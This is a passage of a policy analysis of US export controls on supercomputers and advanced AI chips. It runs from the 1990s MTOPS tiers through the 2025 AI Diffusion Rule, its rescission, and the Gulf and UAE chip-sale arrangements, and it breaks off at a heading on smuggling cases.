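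GAO listed 12 possible changes without endorsing any. One was to control networking equipment, but factories in many countries made it. Another was to rate a computer by the speed it would reach with all its processor slots full, which would address upgrades but not clusters. A third was to attach monitoring devices that reported back to the United States. Officials doubted that these devices could show what a program was for, and warned that an unsupervised owner could tamper with them. None of the proposals offered a simple way to count separate machines together, as BIS now does when it adds up the TPP of a group of AI chips.

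### Industry's case and the missing analysis

The computer industry argued that the controls reduced its sales without protecting anyone. In McLoughlin and Fergusson's account, the industry said that buyers who were refused an American computer would get a comparable one elsewhere. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American manufacturers and trade associations, asked for another increase in the limit. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002, that China was the most important long-term market, and that foreign companies would take that market if the limit stayed the same. Such a server would rate close to 190,000 MTOPS, which President George W. Bush announced as the new limit in January 2002.

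The forecast was wrong. The President's report to Congress named ten companies that would make these servers, but GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was doing so by May 2002. An executive from Unisys was one of the coalition's two chairmen. There was also little sign of lost business. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, six of them for China, and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading supplier, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India that year. In 1998 American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals.

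The 1998 act required the President to justify every increase by addressing foreign supply, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect on national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports did not do this. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Defense officials later said a complete list might be impossible to compile.

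In 2001 the Energy Department concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. The Defense Department's figures showed that computers of 190,000 MTOPS or less met 98% of its computing needs. The President's report nevertheless said that such machines would have little value for countries without the experience to use them. It did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience.

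The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticism but still supported the increase. It argued that clusters could already do most of what the controlled machines did, though perhaps a little more slowly, and that US weapons laboratories were moving to them. However, an October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of complete systems from American manufacturers. Officials within the department were divided. GAO added that a higher limit would spare countries of concern the trouble of building and running clusters.

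A capable government could still get high-performance computing by clustering less powerful computers, but the limits could make that slower and less convenient. Officials never compared how much a particular limit delayed a weapons programme with what it cost American companies, though they needed that comparison to justify the limit. The industry had weak evidence of lost sales, but it was right that ordinary computers were catching up with the limits. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the limit for military buyers in 1996.

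The increase also separated the United States from its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, who normally agreed changes together and still had a common limit of 28,000 MTOPS. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach. The Commerce Department replied that most members wanted to remove computer hardware from the control list.

### A gradual end

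The tiers gradually mattered less, though no single decision abolished them in these years. The merger of 2001 ended the licensing distinction between tiers 1 and 2, and each increase in the limits meant fewer sales to tier 3 needed a licence. Congress kept its own requirements in place. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions of the 1998 act.

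In February 2006 the President replaced MTOPS, which government and industry experts had long considered outdated, with the weighted teraflop. This unit counts trillions of calculations per second and gives extra weight to vector machines, a specialised type of supercomputer. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Tier 3 still existed that June, and tier 4 countries still faced a near-total ban, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). But 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002 would have needed no licence under the new limit.

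## The AI Diffusion Rule: three country tiers and approved operators

The 1996 computer tiers limited the speed of each machine, which worked less well once buyers could link machines together. In January 2025, BIS's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, instead limited the total AI computing power that most countries could buy. Approved data centre operators could exceed the limit if they accepted security, reporting and customer checks. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before companies had to comply with it. The rule is therefore good evidence of how officials designed such a scheme and who objected to it, but not of how well it would have worked.

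### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, mainly targeted China. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes them as a "chokepoint" strategy, because BIS also restricted chipmaking machines, their parts and design software, where the United States and its allies were well ahead. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough that it could sell them to Chinese companies without a licence.

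In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test. A data centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if it had a lower TPP but packed a lot of computing power into a small area. The H100's TPP was more than three times that limit. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It did so partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Sales elsewhere needed a licence only for certain buyers and uses.

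This left BIS with little information about sales to most countries. If a new trading company in Kuala Lumpur, with Malaysian owners on paper, had ordered 500 H100s in 2024, the seller would have had to consider any warning signs but would not have had to apply to BIS, so no official would have seen the order or asked which data centre the chips were for. The Carnegie Endowment reports that smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls, and expects new controls there to move it again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

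BIS gave a similar reason for the 2025 rule. According to Gibson Dunn, it said Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The headquarters test already covered those subsidiaries, but it relied on sellers to identify them. Other Chinese companies were renting chips in foreign data centres.

### Three tiers and a national cap

BIS (2025) reversed the earlier approach by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world and then exempting some buyers.

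| Tier | Members | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allied | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies from these countries, once the chips' owner had signed a certificate |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Licence normally approved up to a national cap, then refused |
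| Embargoed | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial |

The rule's restrictions depended on both the data centre's location and the company's headquarters. A German company could import chips freely for a data centre in Frankfurt, but an Indian company could not use the same exemption for a data centre there, because its ultimate parent was in the middle tier.

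The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country, counting the chips it had licensed rather than those in the country's data centres. The total would therefore stay the same if someone later smuggled a shipment to China.

The United States could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if that country's government gave it assurances. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the required commitment as alignment with American chip controls, and notes that the rule gave middle-tier countries no way to join the allied tier. Chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count against the cap.

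The rule also made an exception for small orders, letting each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A parent company and its subsidiaries shared one allowance. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. BIS required advance notice only for shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, so it might learn of other purchases only after the chips had left.

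### Model weights and rented training

BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers set during an AI model's training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, and can send the copy abroad in seconds. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control by citing official assessments that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

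The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights or the model was less capable than the best published one. Companies from the allied tier could move weights between secure facilities in most countries without a licence, while companies from elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. BIS claimed authority even over models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would all learn of this claim, or apply to BIS if they did.

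The rule placed some limits on remote access too. Owners who imported chips under the allied exemption had to promise not to rent them out for training a controlled model to a company from outside the allied tier. Approved operators accepted a similar condition. Gibson Dunn presents this as an attempt to close the loophole for Chinese companies that rented chips abroad, but the text restricted only the largest training runs. Suppose a Shenzhen company rented 5,000 H100s for six months (about 15.8 million seconds) and ran them at 40% of their peak speed:

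5,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 15.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is less than a third of the threshold, so the rental would not have broken this condition. Approved operators could also rent out chips for running finished models. BIS said it would prohibit that only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

### Validated end users in China from 2007

The rule's approved operators were a new version of the "validated end user" status that the Commerce Department began offering to companies in China in June 2007. A company that passed one review could receive certain controlled goods without needing a licence for each shipment. BIS (2007) named the first five companies that October. They had imported about $54.3 million of goods under licence in 2006, or 18% of all licensed American exports to China, according to FreightWaves' *Commerce approves first 5 Chinese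 firms for VEU status*.

In return, these companies had to let American officials review their records and visit their sites. But GAO found in September 2008 that the Commerce Department had no agreement with the Chinese government covering such visits. The department planned to use a classified 2004 understanding on checks of licensed goods. That understanding required an end-user statement for shipments, which brought back some of the paperwork that validated status was supposed to remove. The department's procedures for choosing and carrying out visits were still in draft.

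GAO recommended suspending the programme until the department had settled both matters. The department disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding was sufficient. There was little trade to inspect, since by June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment had received any under the programme.

The Wisconsin Project, which had also opposed supercomputer sales, alleged that two of the first five companies had ties to the Chinese military. BIS's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008) replied that the programme kept American goods in commercial use and gave nobody access to "strategic military equipment". According to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, BIS reportedly stopped taking new applications in mid-2008, and the programme nearly collapsed before China agreed in early 2009 to give BIS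 access to sites.

A company can promise to admit inspectors, but its government can still keep them out. BIS took some account of this when it extended validated status to data centres in October 2024 and revised the scheme in the diffusion rule. Under the guidelines, a national operator's eligibility depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the operator's status if either government ended that arrangement.

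### Universal and national operators

The diffusion rule created two kinds of approved operator. Companies from the allied tier could apply for universal status, which covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed tier. Companies from either the allied or the middle tier could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time.

A universal operator had no fixed limit on its number of chips, but it could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but only 70,000 of those in Malaysia. To use the full 250,000, it would need sites in at least four middle-tier countries.

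These shares would have required little change in the industry as a whole. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than 75% was in the United States and allied countries combined. An individual company could still have had a very different distribution.

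The rule limited national operators to 633 million TPP in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected companies to need for the most advanced models. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments would review applications.

The owner of the chips had to apply, and any other company that operated them needed approval too. In the earlier example of 1,000 H100s in a leased hall, the finance company that owned the chips and the cloud provider that ran them would both have needed national status. BIS could also have required written assurances from the property firm.

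Both kinds of operator had to follow a long list of guidelines. The main ones were:

| Subject | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Chips | Report twice a year on the chips at its sites, including any that it had lost, moved or sold |
| Location | Universal operators: tell BIS about new sites and moves between countries. National operators: explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers |
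| Customers | Check who they were and what they used the chips for. National operators also had to send BIS a customer list twice a year |
| Training | Get BIS's permission before training a controlled model outside the allied tier or for a company from outside it |
| Owners | Be free of control or influence from the embargoed tier, and report investments and loans from there |
| Equipment | Stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from embargoed-tier companies |
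| Site and staff | Meet a strict US government standard for cloud security, have no windows in server areas, keep guards or intruder alarms working at all hours, and vet staff |
| Inspection | Keep records for five years and let BIS audit both the records and the sites |

These duties would have given BIS much more information than an ordinary export licence, especially about where the chips were. They would have provided less information about customers than about chip locations. A twice-yearly list from a Malaysian operator might include a new tenant from Shenzhen, but universal operators did not have to send such lists, so BIS would have had to ask an American universal operator for its records. A list of names would also not reveal hidden ownership. BIS applied its detailed ownership test to the operator and left the operator to investigate its customers.

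The main penalty was loss of approved status, which would have stopped further imports under that status. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

### How many H100s each buyer could receive

The table converts the limits into numbers of chips to make them easier to compare. It uses Poland as the middle-tier country and a TPP of 15,832 for the H100 and 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200.

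| Recipient in Poland | Limit in TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary licensed buyers together, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,899 | 21,944 |
| The same, with the full increase for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,798 | 43,889 |
| One national operator, by the end of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | 99,956 | 43,958 |
| One national operator, in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,858 | 140,667 |
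| One small buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 747 |

One national operator could therefore have had more than six times as many chips by 2027 as all the ordinary licensed buyers in Poland together. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for universal and national operators would not count against the country's cap, and Harithas says the same of small orders. The cap thus limited how much computing power could go to larger buyers that BIS had not approved in advance, not how much Poland could have in total.

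The allowance for small buyers was the rule's weakest point. Carnegie Endowment warned that one company could set up several shell companies and claim an allowance for each. Thirty shells could have received 50,970 H100s in a year, more than a country's cap for three years. Because the allowance belonged to the ultimate parent, the shells would have had to hide their common ownership, but BIS would have relied mainly on buyers' own statements to detect this. Carnegie Endowment proposed cutting the allowance to about 300 H100s a year at first, which it thought would be enough for research and small businesses.

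### Objections and replies

Many governments objected to their place in the middle tier. Harithas points out that it included Poland and the Baltic states, despite their strong support for American security policy, and that it grouped Israel, India and Switzerland with Yemen. He suggests that the United States wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement closely matched its own. Gibson Dunn gives much the same explanation.

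That is a reasonable test for a rule meant to prevent diversion, but it suited the European Union badly. Goods normally move from Germany to Poland without customs checks, so enforcing the boundary between the two tiers would have depended mostly on companies' own compliance. The Carnegie Endowment judged the smuggling risk from the excluded European countries to be low, and recommended adding the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland to the allied tier. It also wanted the United States to say openly that other countries could earn a move to a higher tier.

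The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected to the hierarchy, arguing that it implied a world in which a small group of countries dominated the rest. Supporters could reply that few middle-tier countries were trying to build the most advanced models. Harithas thinks this doesn't address the objection, because forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

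Critics also expected the rule to reduce American companies' sales. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 middle-tier countries and predicted lower demand for American chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answered that a universal operator could place up to 7% of its computing power in a country, probably hundreds of thousands of chips. The Carnegie Endowment thought the national cap was enough for much of the commercial use in most countries, since few data centres had close to 50,000 H100s, but it expected India to reach the cap quickly.

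Harithas estimated how restrictive the cap would become. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion. He calculates that the same TPP would allow only 13,192 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 6,400 of the chips he expected by 2027 if performance kept doubling every 1.9 years. A country would lose no computing power by buying newer chips, because the smaller number would have the same total TPP. But the cap would shrink relative to the clusters companies built elsewhere, and a country would need less money to reach it as computing power became cheaper.

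Critics also objected that the caps would push countries towards other suppliers. Brookings argued that these countries would build computing systems without American technology, which would weaken the American lead. Harithas replied that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia in early 2025 and could not fill the gap soon. He worried more that middle-tier countries would gradually come to work together on less advanced systems of their own. He also thought that the exemption for published weights would encourage them to use and release open models, where Chinese developers were already strong.

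Approved operators would not have fully resolved this concern. A government that wants computing power under its own control may not accept an American company's data centre as a substitute. It could support a local company's application for national status, but that company would need approval from four American departments and might have to replace Chinese networking equipment. Harithas expected both steps to be harder for middle-tier companies than for the large American cloud providers, which already met many of the requirements.

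The scheme would also have been hard to administer. BIS would have had to license larger chip orders for most of the world, track more than a hundred national totals and audit operators against 19 sets of requirements. Licences would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four, and each application would have needed a purchase order or similar contract. BIS said it would decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, as appropriate, but the text set no similar target for national status.

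Defenders could reply that the caps were meant to make enforcement easier. Harithas describes them as an admission that BIS could not watch every data centre, and would instead leave fewer spare chips in circulation and direct large orders to operators it could audit. This is a sensible way to use a small number of inspectors, but some limits added work without much benefit. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the 7% limit did little for security, given the 25% limit and the operators' other duties. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed retaining similar caps for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which it thought could overtake the United States, while keeping small orders easy everywhere.

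### Non-enforcement, H200 sales to China and rescission

Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, and with some of the security requirements from January 2026. Just before the May date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS also promised a replacement. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda listed the rule under a new title beginning with "Rescinding" (BIS, 2025), but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

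The administration considered several replacements. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment expected new controls on Malaysia and Thailand, and described negotiating with governments one at a time as an alternative. In July the press reported on a draft rule for those two countries. In March 2026 it reported on a much broader draft that would again have required licences worldwide, with stricter conditions for larger orders. The Commerce Department withdrew that draft the same month. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* criticises the uncertainty that this long delay caused. Meanwhile, the administration approved large sales to the Gulf through separate agreements.

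It also relaxed its policy towards China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and for each product a supplier could send China at most half the computing power it sold to American customers.

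Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have reviewed all these sales with a presumption of denial. US approval did not guarantee that the chips would reach China, where the government was encouraging companies to buy domestic ones. Nvidia said in February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

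BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the document that introduced its new remote-access rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the exemptions for allies and small orders, and validated status for data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and its claim to authority over foreign-made chips worldwide. National Law Review notes that the general validated-end-user programme, which began with the five Chinese companies in 2007, remains available.

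## The Gulf agreements: large chip sales with conditions on the operator

While BIS left the diffusion rule unenforced, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated their own access to advanced chips. BIS presumed approval for both countries, but the orders were very large and both countries had close ties to China, so the biggest applications became political decisions. The United States agreed on general terms with each government, then approved sales to named companies that accepted conditions on how they would run the chips.

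### Microsoft's stake in G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the royal family. Its past work with Huawei worried American officials. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 promised to divest from Huawei, and around the same time told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the choice of Microsoft over Huawei "generally a positive development", according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

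The two companies backed the deal with an assurance agreement negotiated with both governments, but its full text is not public. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London. Courts in many countries enforce arbitration awards, so Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati judges. But it would have to bring the claim against a company it partly owns, whose chairman oversees national security in the UAE, where Microsoft has its data centres.

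### The May 2025 agreements and the Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump visited the Gulf the week BIS announced it would drop the diffusion rule. In Riyadh, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a framework for AI cooperation and a data centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. G42 would build the campus, and the Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle were to run the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and the partners planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

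One gigawatt could power about 400,000 GB300s, at roughly 2.5 kilowatts each including cooling. That is about 30 times as many as the diffusion rule's three-year cap would have allowed for ordinary licensed buyers in the UAE. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there.

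### Approved chips and delivered chips

The first large licences took months. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received new licences in September, and Smith said the company had met "very strict conditions" to get its approvals. BIS also approved chips for Oracle's projects in the UAE. Later in November, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain themselves.

| Buyer and date | Quantity | Equivalent in H100s | Status |
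|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE, under Biden-era licences | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 | In the country, according to Microsoft |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 | Licensed |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 132,000 | Approved |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 132,000 | Approved |

The H100 column compares chips by TPP, on the assumption that Microsoft converted its figures in the same way. It uses the same rating for a GB300 as Harithas, about 60,000 TPP. That rating is for 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them. For 8-bit or 16-bit work, 35,000 GB300s equal about 80,000 H100s. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module containing two of these processors. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, the totals for G42 and Humain would double.

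Even on the lower count of processors, G42's approval was more than two and a half times the diffusion rule's cap for all ordinary buyers in the UAE, and about five times Microsoft's two totals combined. The policy therefore went well beyond placing American cloud providers in the Gulf, although without figures for Oracle and other American companies, it is unclear whether Emirati companies received most of the chips.

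The 2025 approvals are a poor guide to how many chips were in either country by December 2026. An approval allows a supplier to ship chips but does not show that they arrived, and US law generally keeps licence records confidential. Slow deliveries could have kept the number below the approved total. The UAE's number could also have been far above it, because the main buyers there have not needed licences since July 2026.

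### What the buyers promised

The Commerce Department conditioned the November 2025 approvals on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". NDTV Profit reports that the wider agreements contain terms against diversion to foreign adversaries, but people familiar with the deals would not describe the security conditions on the chips. The table separates the published promises from what remains secret.

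| Condition | What is public | Who checks | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese equipment | G42 promised to stop buying it and to divest from Huawei; Humain promised not to buy from Huawei | Microsoft has a seat on G42's board; any US inspections are secret | Arbitration against G42; refusal of later sales |
| Who runs the halls | American companies are to operate the UAE data centres | Secret | Refusal of later sales |
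| Customer screening | The agreements forbid diversion to adversaries; the screening standard is secret | The operator first, then exporters that ask about its customers | Penalties if a sale or transfer breaks US export rules |
| Physical and network security | Requirements exist; their contents are secret | Secret | Suspension of a licence, or fines |
| Reporting | G42 and Humain must report; the contents and timing are secret | The Commerce Department | Suspension of a licence, or fines |
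| Audits | BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE; any right to enter these sites is secret | BIS, working with Emirati authorities | Refusal of later sales |
| Investment in the United States | The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion, and data centres there at least as large as those at home | The White House and the Commerce Department | Delay or refusal of later sales |

The ban on Chinese equipment is the easiest technical condition to inspect, because a visitor can read the maker's name on a network switch. It applies to G42 and Humain but not to every company they connect to. For example, Emirati telecom companies built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment.

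The promise about operators is less clear. Microsoft controls the accounts and logs in its own cloud, but the published terms do not require an American company to run the 35,000 chips approved for G42. If G42 runs them itself, it will be the first to check its own customers, and its chairman is a senior member of the Emirati government. The security plans for supercomputers had the same weakness when the people reading the logs answered to the buyer's government.

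The secret conditions may resemble what BIS required in 2024 of data centres seeking validated end user status. Silicon reported that those data centres had to disclose their customers, submit reports and allow inspections. Breaking a licence condition violates the EAR, so BIS could fine the company or put it on the Entity List. Outsiders would struggle to judge how likely that is without knowing what the company has to report and how often inspectors visit.

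Investment is the most visible condition, and approvals seem to have depended on it. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had licensed Nvidia sales after the UAE planned matching investments in the United States. Such investments may benefit the American economy and give Emirati companies assets they would not want to lose, but they do not show who is using a chip in Abu Dhabi.

### The UAE's preapproved entities

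In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences for the UAE's most important buyers with a list of exempt recipients. It moved the UAE out of Group D and into column A:5, which includes close allies. This would normally have lifted the destination-based licence requirement for AI chips for the whole country, but BIS kept the requirement for recipients not on the list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects press reports that advanced computing hardware had become licence-free for the UAE in general.

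The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
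| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else | Licence needed | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The list treats some recipients in a country differently from others, as the 2008 exception for India's inspected reactors did. Unlike India's list of plants that inspectors could visit, this one names companies, and it gives no address for G42 or Core42. G42 could therefore move servers between its sites in the UAE without breaching the terms of its approval.

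The American companies also gained access to other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a site. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says this was meant to help them build data centres in the UAE. To add another company, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and decide within 30 days. The procedure does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which would have helped review data centre operators under the diffusion rule.

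BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become US companies by April 2027. If they do not, they can still apply to stay on the list. The rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, American courts could reach its managers and assets more easily. But its ownership might not change, and the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi.

The July rule also leaves a gap, because licence conditions apply only to chips received under a licence. For chips that arrive without one, the list itself does not require companies to report on them, admit auditors or meet a security standard. The unpublished agreements may impose these duties. If they do not, the UAE's approved buyers have fewer formal duties for chips delivered after July 2026 than for earlier ones.

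The list also does not screen tenants. The final recipient and all "end users" must be approved, but the EAR defines an end user as someone who receives and uses the exported item. A company that rents computing time from G42 receives no chip, so it probably does not need to be on the list. Any limit on such tenants has to come from the private agreements or from BIS's end-use controls, which still apply to listed companies.

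Saudi Arabia has no similar list. It remains in Group D, so Humain still needs licences, and BIS can change the conditions each time Humain applies for more chips.

### What changed for the UAE in November 2026

Law firms describe the UAE's position under the November 2026 rule differently. Holland & Knight list a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman name five countries with new requirements, and the UAE is not among them.

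The opening summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds those five countries "in addition to the current license requirements". Exporters already needed licences for unlisted buyers in the UAE, so the UAE was not a sixth new country. For the most powerful chips, the July rule had based that requirement on the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS chose to enforce in only some places. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement, so BIS had to name the UAE separately to keep control of these chips. This is consistent with Holland & Knight's account.

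The position most likely stayed as it was in July, with listed companies able to buy without a licence and others needing one. The July rule had already named the UAE in the licence requirement for less powerful AI chips. If BIS had not done the same for the stronger ones in November, an unlisted Emirati company would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for an H100, which would make little sense.

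American companies outside the list of eight face stricter licensing rules in the UAE than in the five newly controlled countries. A US-headquartered cloud provider can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but in Abu Dhabi it needs a licence unless it is on the list.

The November rule added one restriction that applies even to listed companies, including G42 and Microsoft. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that they know provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. That threshold equals about 200 GB300s, or 0.6% of G42's 2025 approval.

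### American operators or a national cap

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that it was easy to check whether large server racks were still in place. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 486 racks of 72, which a small team could count in a day. A smuggler would have to remove racks weighing more than a tonne each from a guarded building. A few large campuses are also much easier to inspect than hundreds of small server rooms.

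Supporters are right that, for data centres Microsoft runs itself, relying on an American operator gives more control than a national cap. The diffusion rule's national totals would not have shown how companies used the chips. Microsoft knows which customers hold accounts in its cloud and can shut an account down. It also has far more to lose in the United States than a local operator with no American assets.

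That argument is much weaker for G42's own chips. It also assumes that American operators will try hard to detect prohibited customers, even though each large tenant brings in revenue. The policy also depends on American companies continuing to build in the Gulf. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes recent comments by President Trump about possible restrictions on US companies' data centres abroad, though it was unclear what policy might follow.

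Some national security officials in the Trump administration opposed the sales because of the Gulf states' continuing ties to Beijing. They feared that the chips, or AI systems built with them, could benefit China's military. A cap would not have prevented this, but it would have limited the computing power involved. Theft by a middleman is less likely at a large campus controlled by one government, but a change in that government's policy would be more serious.

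After a breach, the United States could stop new sales, block software updates and spare parts, or order American staff to leave, but the servers could keep running for some time. Stopping new sales is a serious threat for now, because both Gulf states want more chips. The partners plan to build the Abu Dhabi campus in stages, and newer chips quickly make older ones less competitive.

Carrying out that threat would also harm the United States. Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have committed to projects in the UAE, and the Federal Register describes the country as a military partner and a major investor in the American economy. A serious breach might justify cutting off supplies anyway, but a smaller one, such as a late report or a badly screened tenant, probably would not, and the public might never hear of it. This makes the expiry of G42's approval in April 2027 useful, because BIS can then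 ask for evidence of compliance without first accusing the company of a breach.

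## Southeast Asia: smuggled chips and rented chips

Most buyers in Southeast Asia needed no American licence until November 2026, so BIS could rarely set terms for sales there. The biggest buyers in the Gulf did need licences, which let the United States attach conditions to their orders.

These sales could benefit Chinese companies in two ways. A middleman could buy servers for a data centre in Malaysia and secretly send them on to China, which broke US law. Or a company in Malaysia could keep the servers and rent them to a Chinese company, which was usually lawful. The seller's paperwork could look the same in both cases.

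### Smuggling cases in American courts

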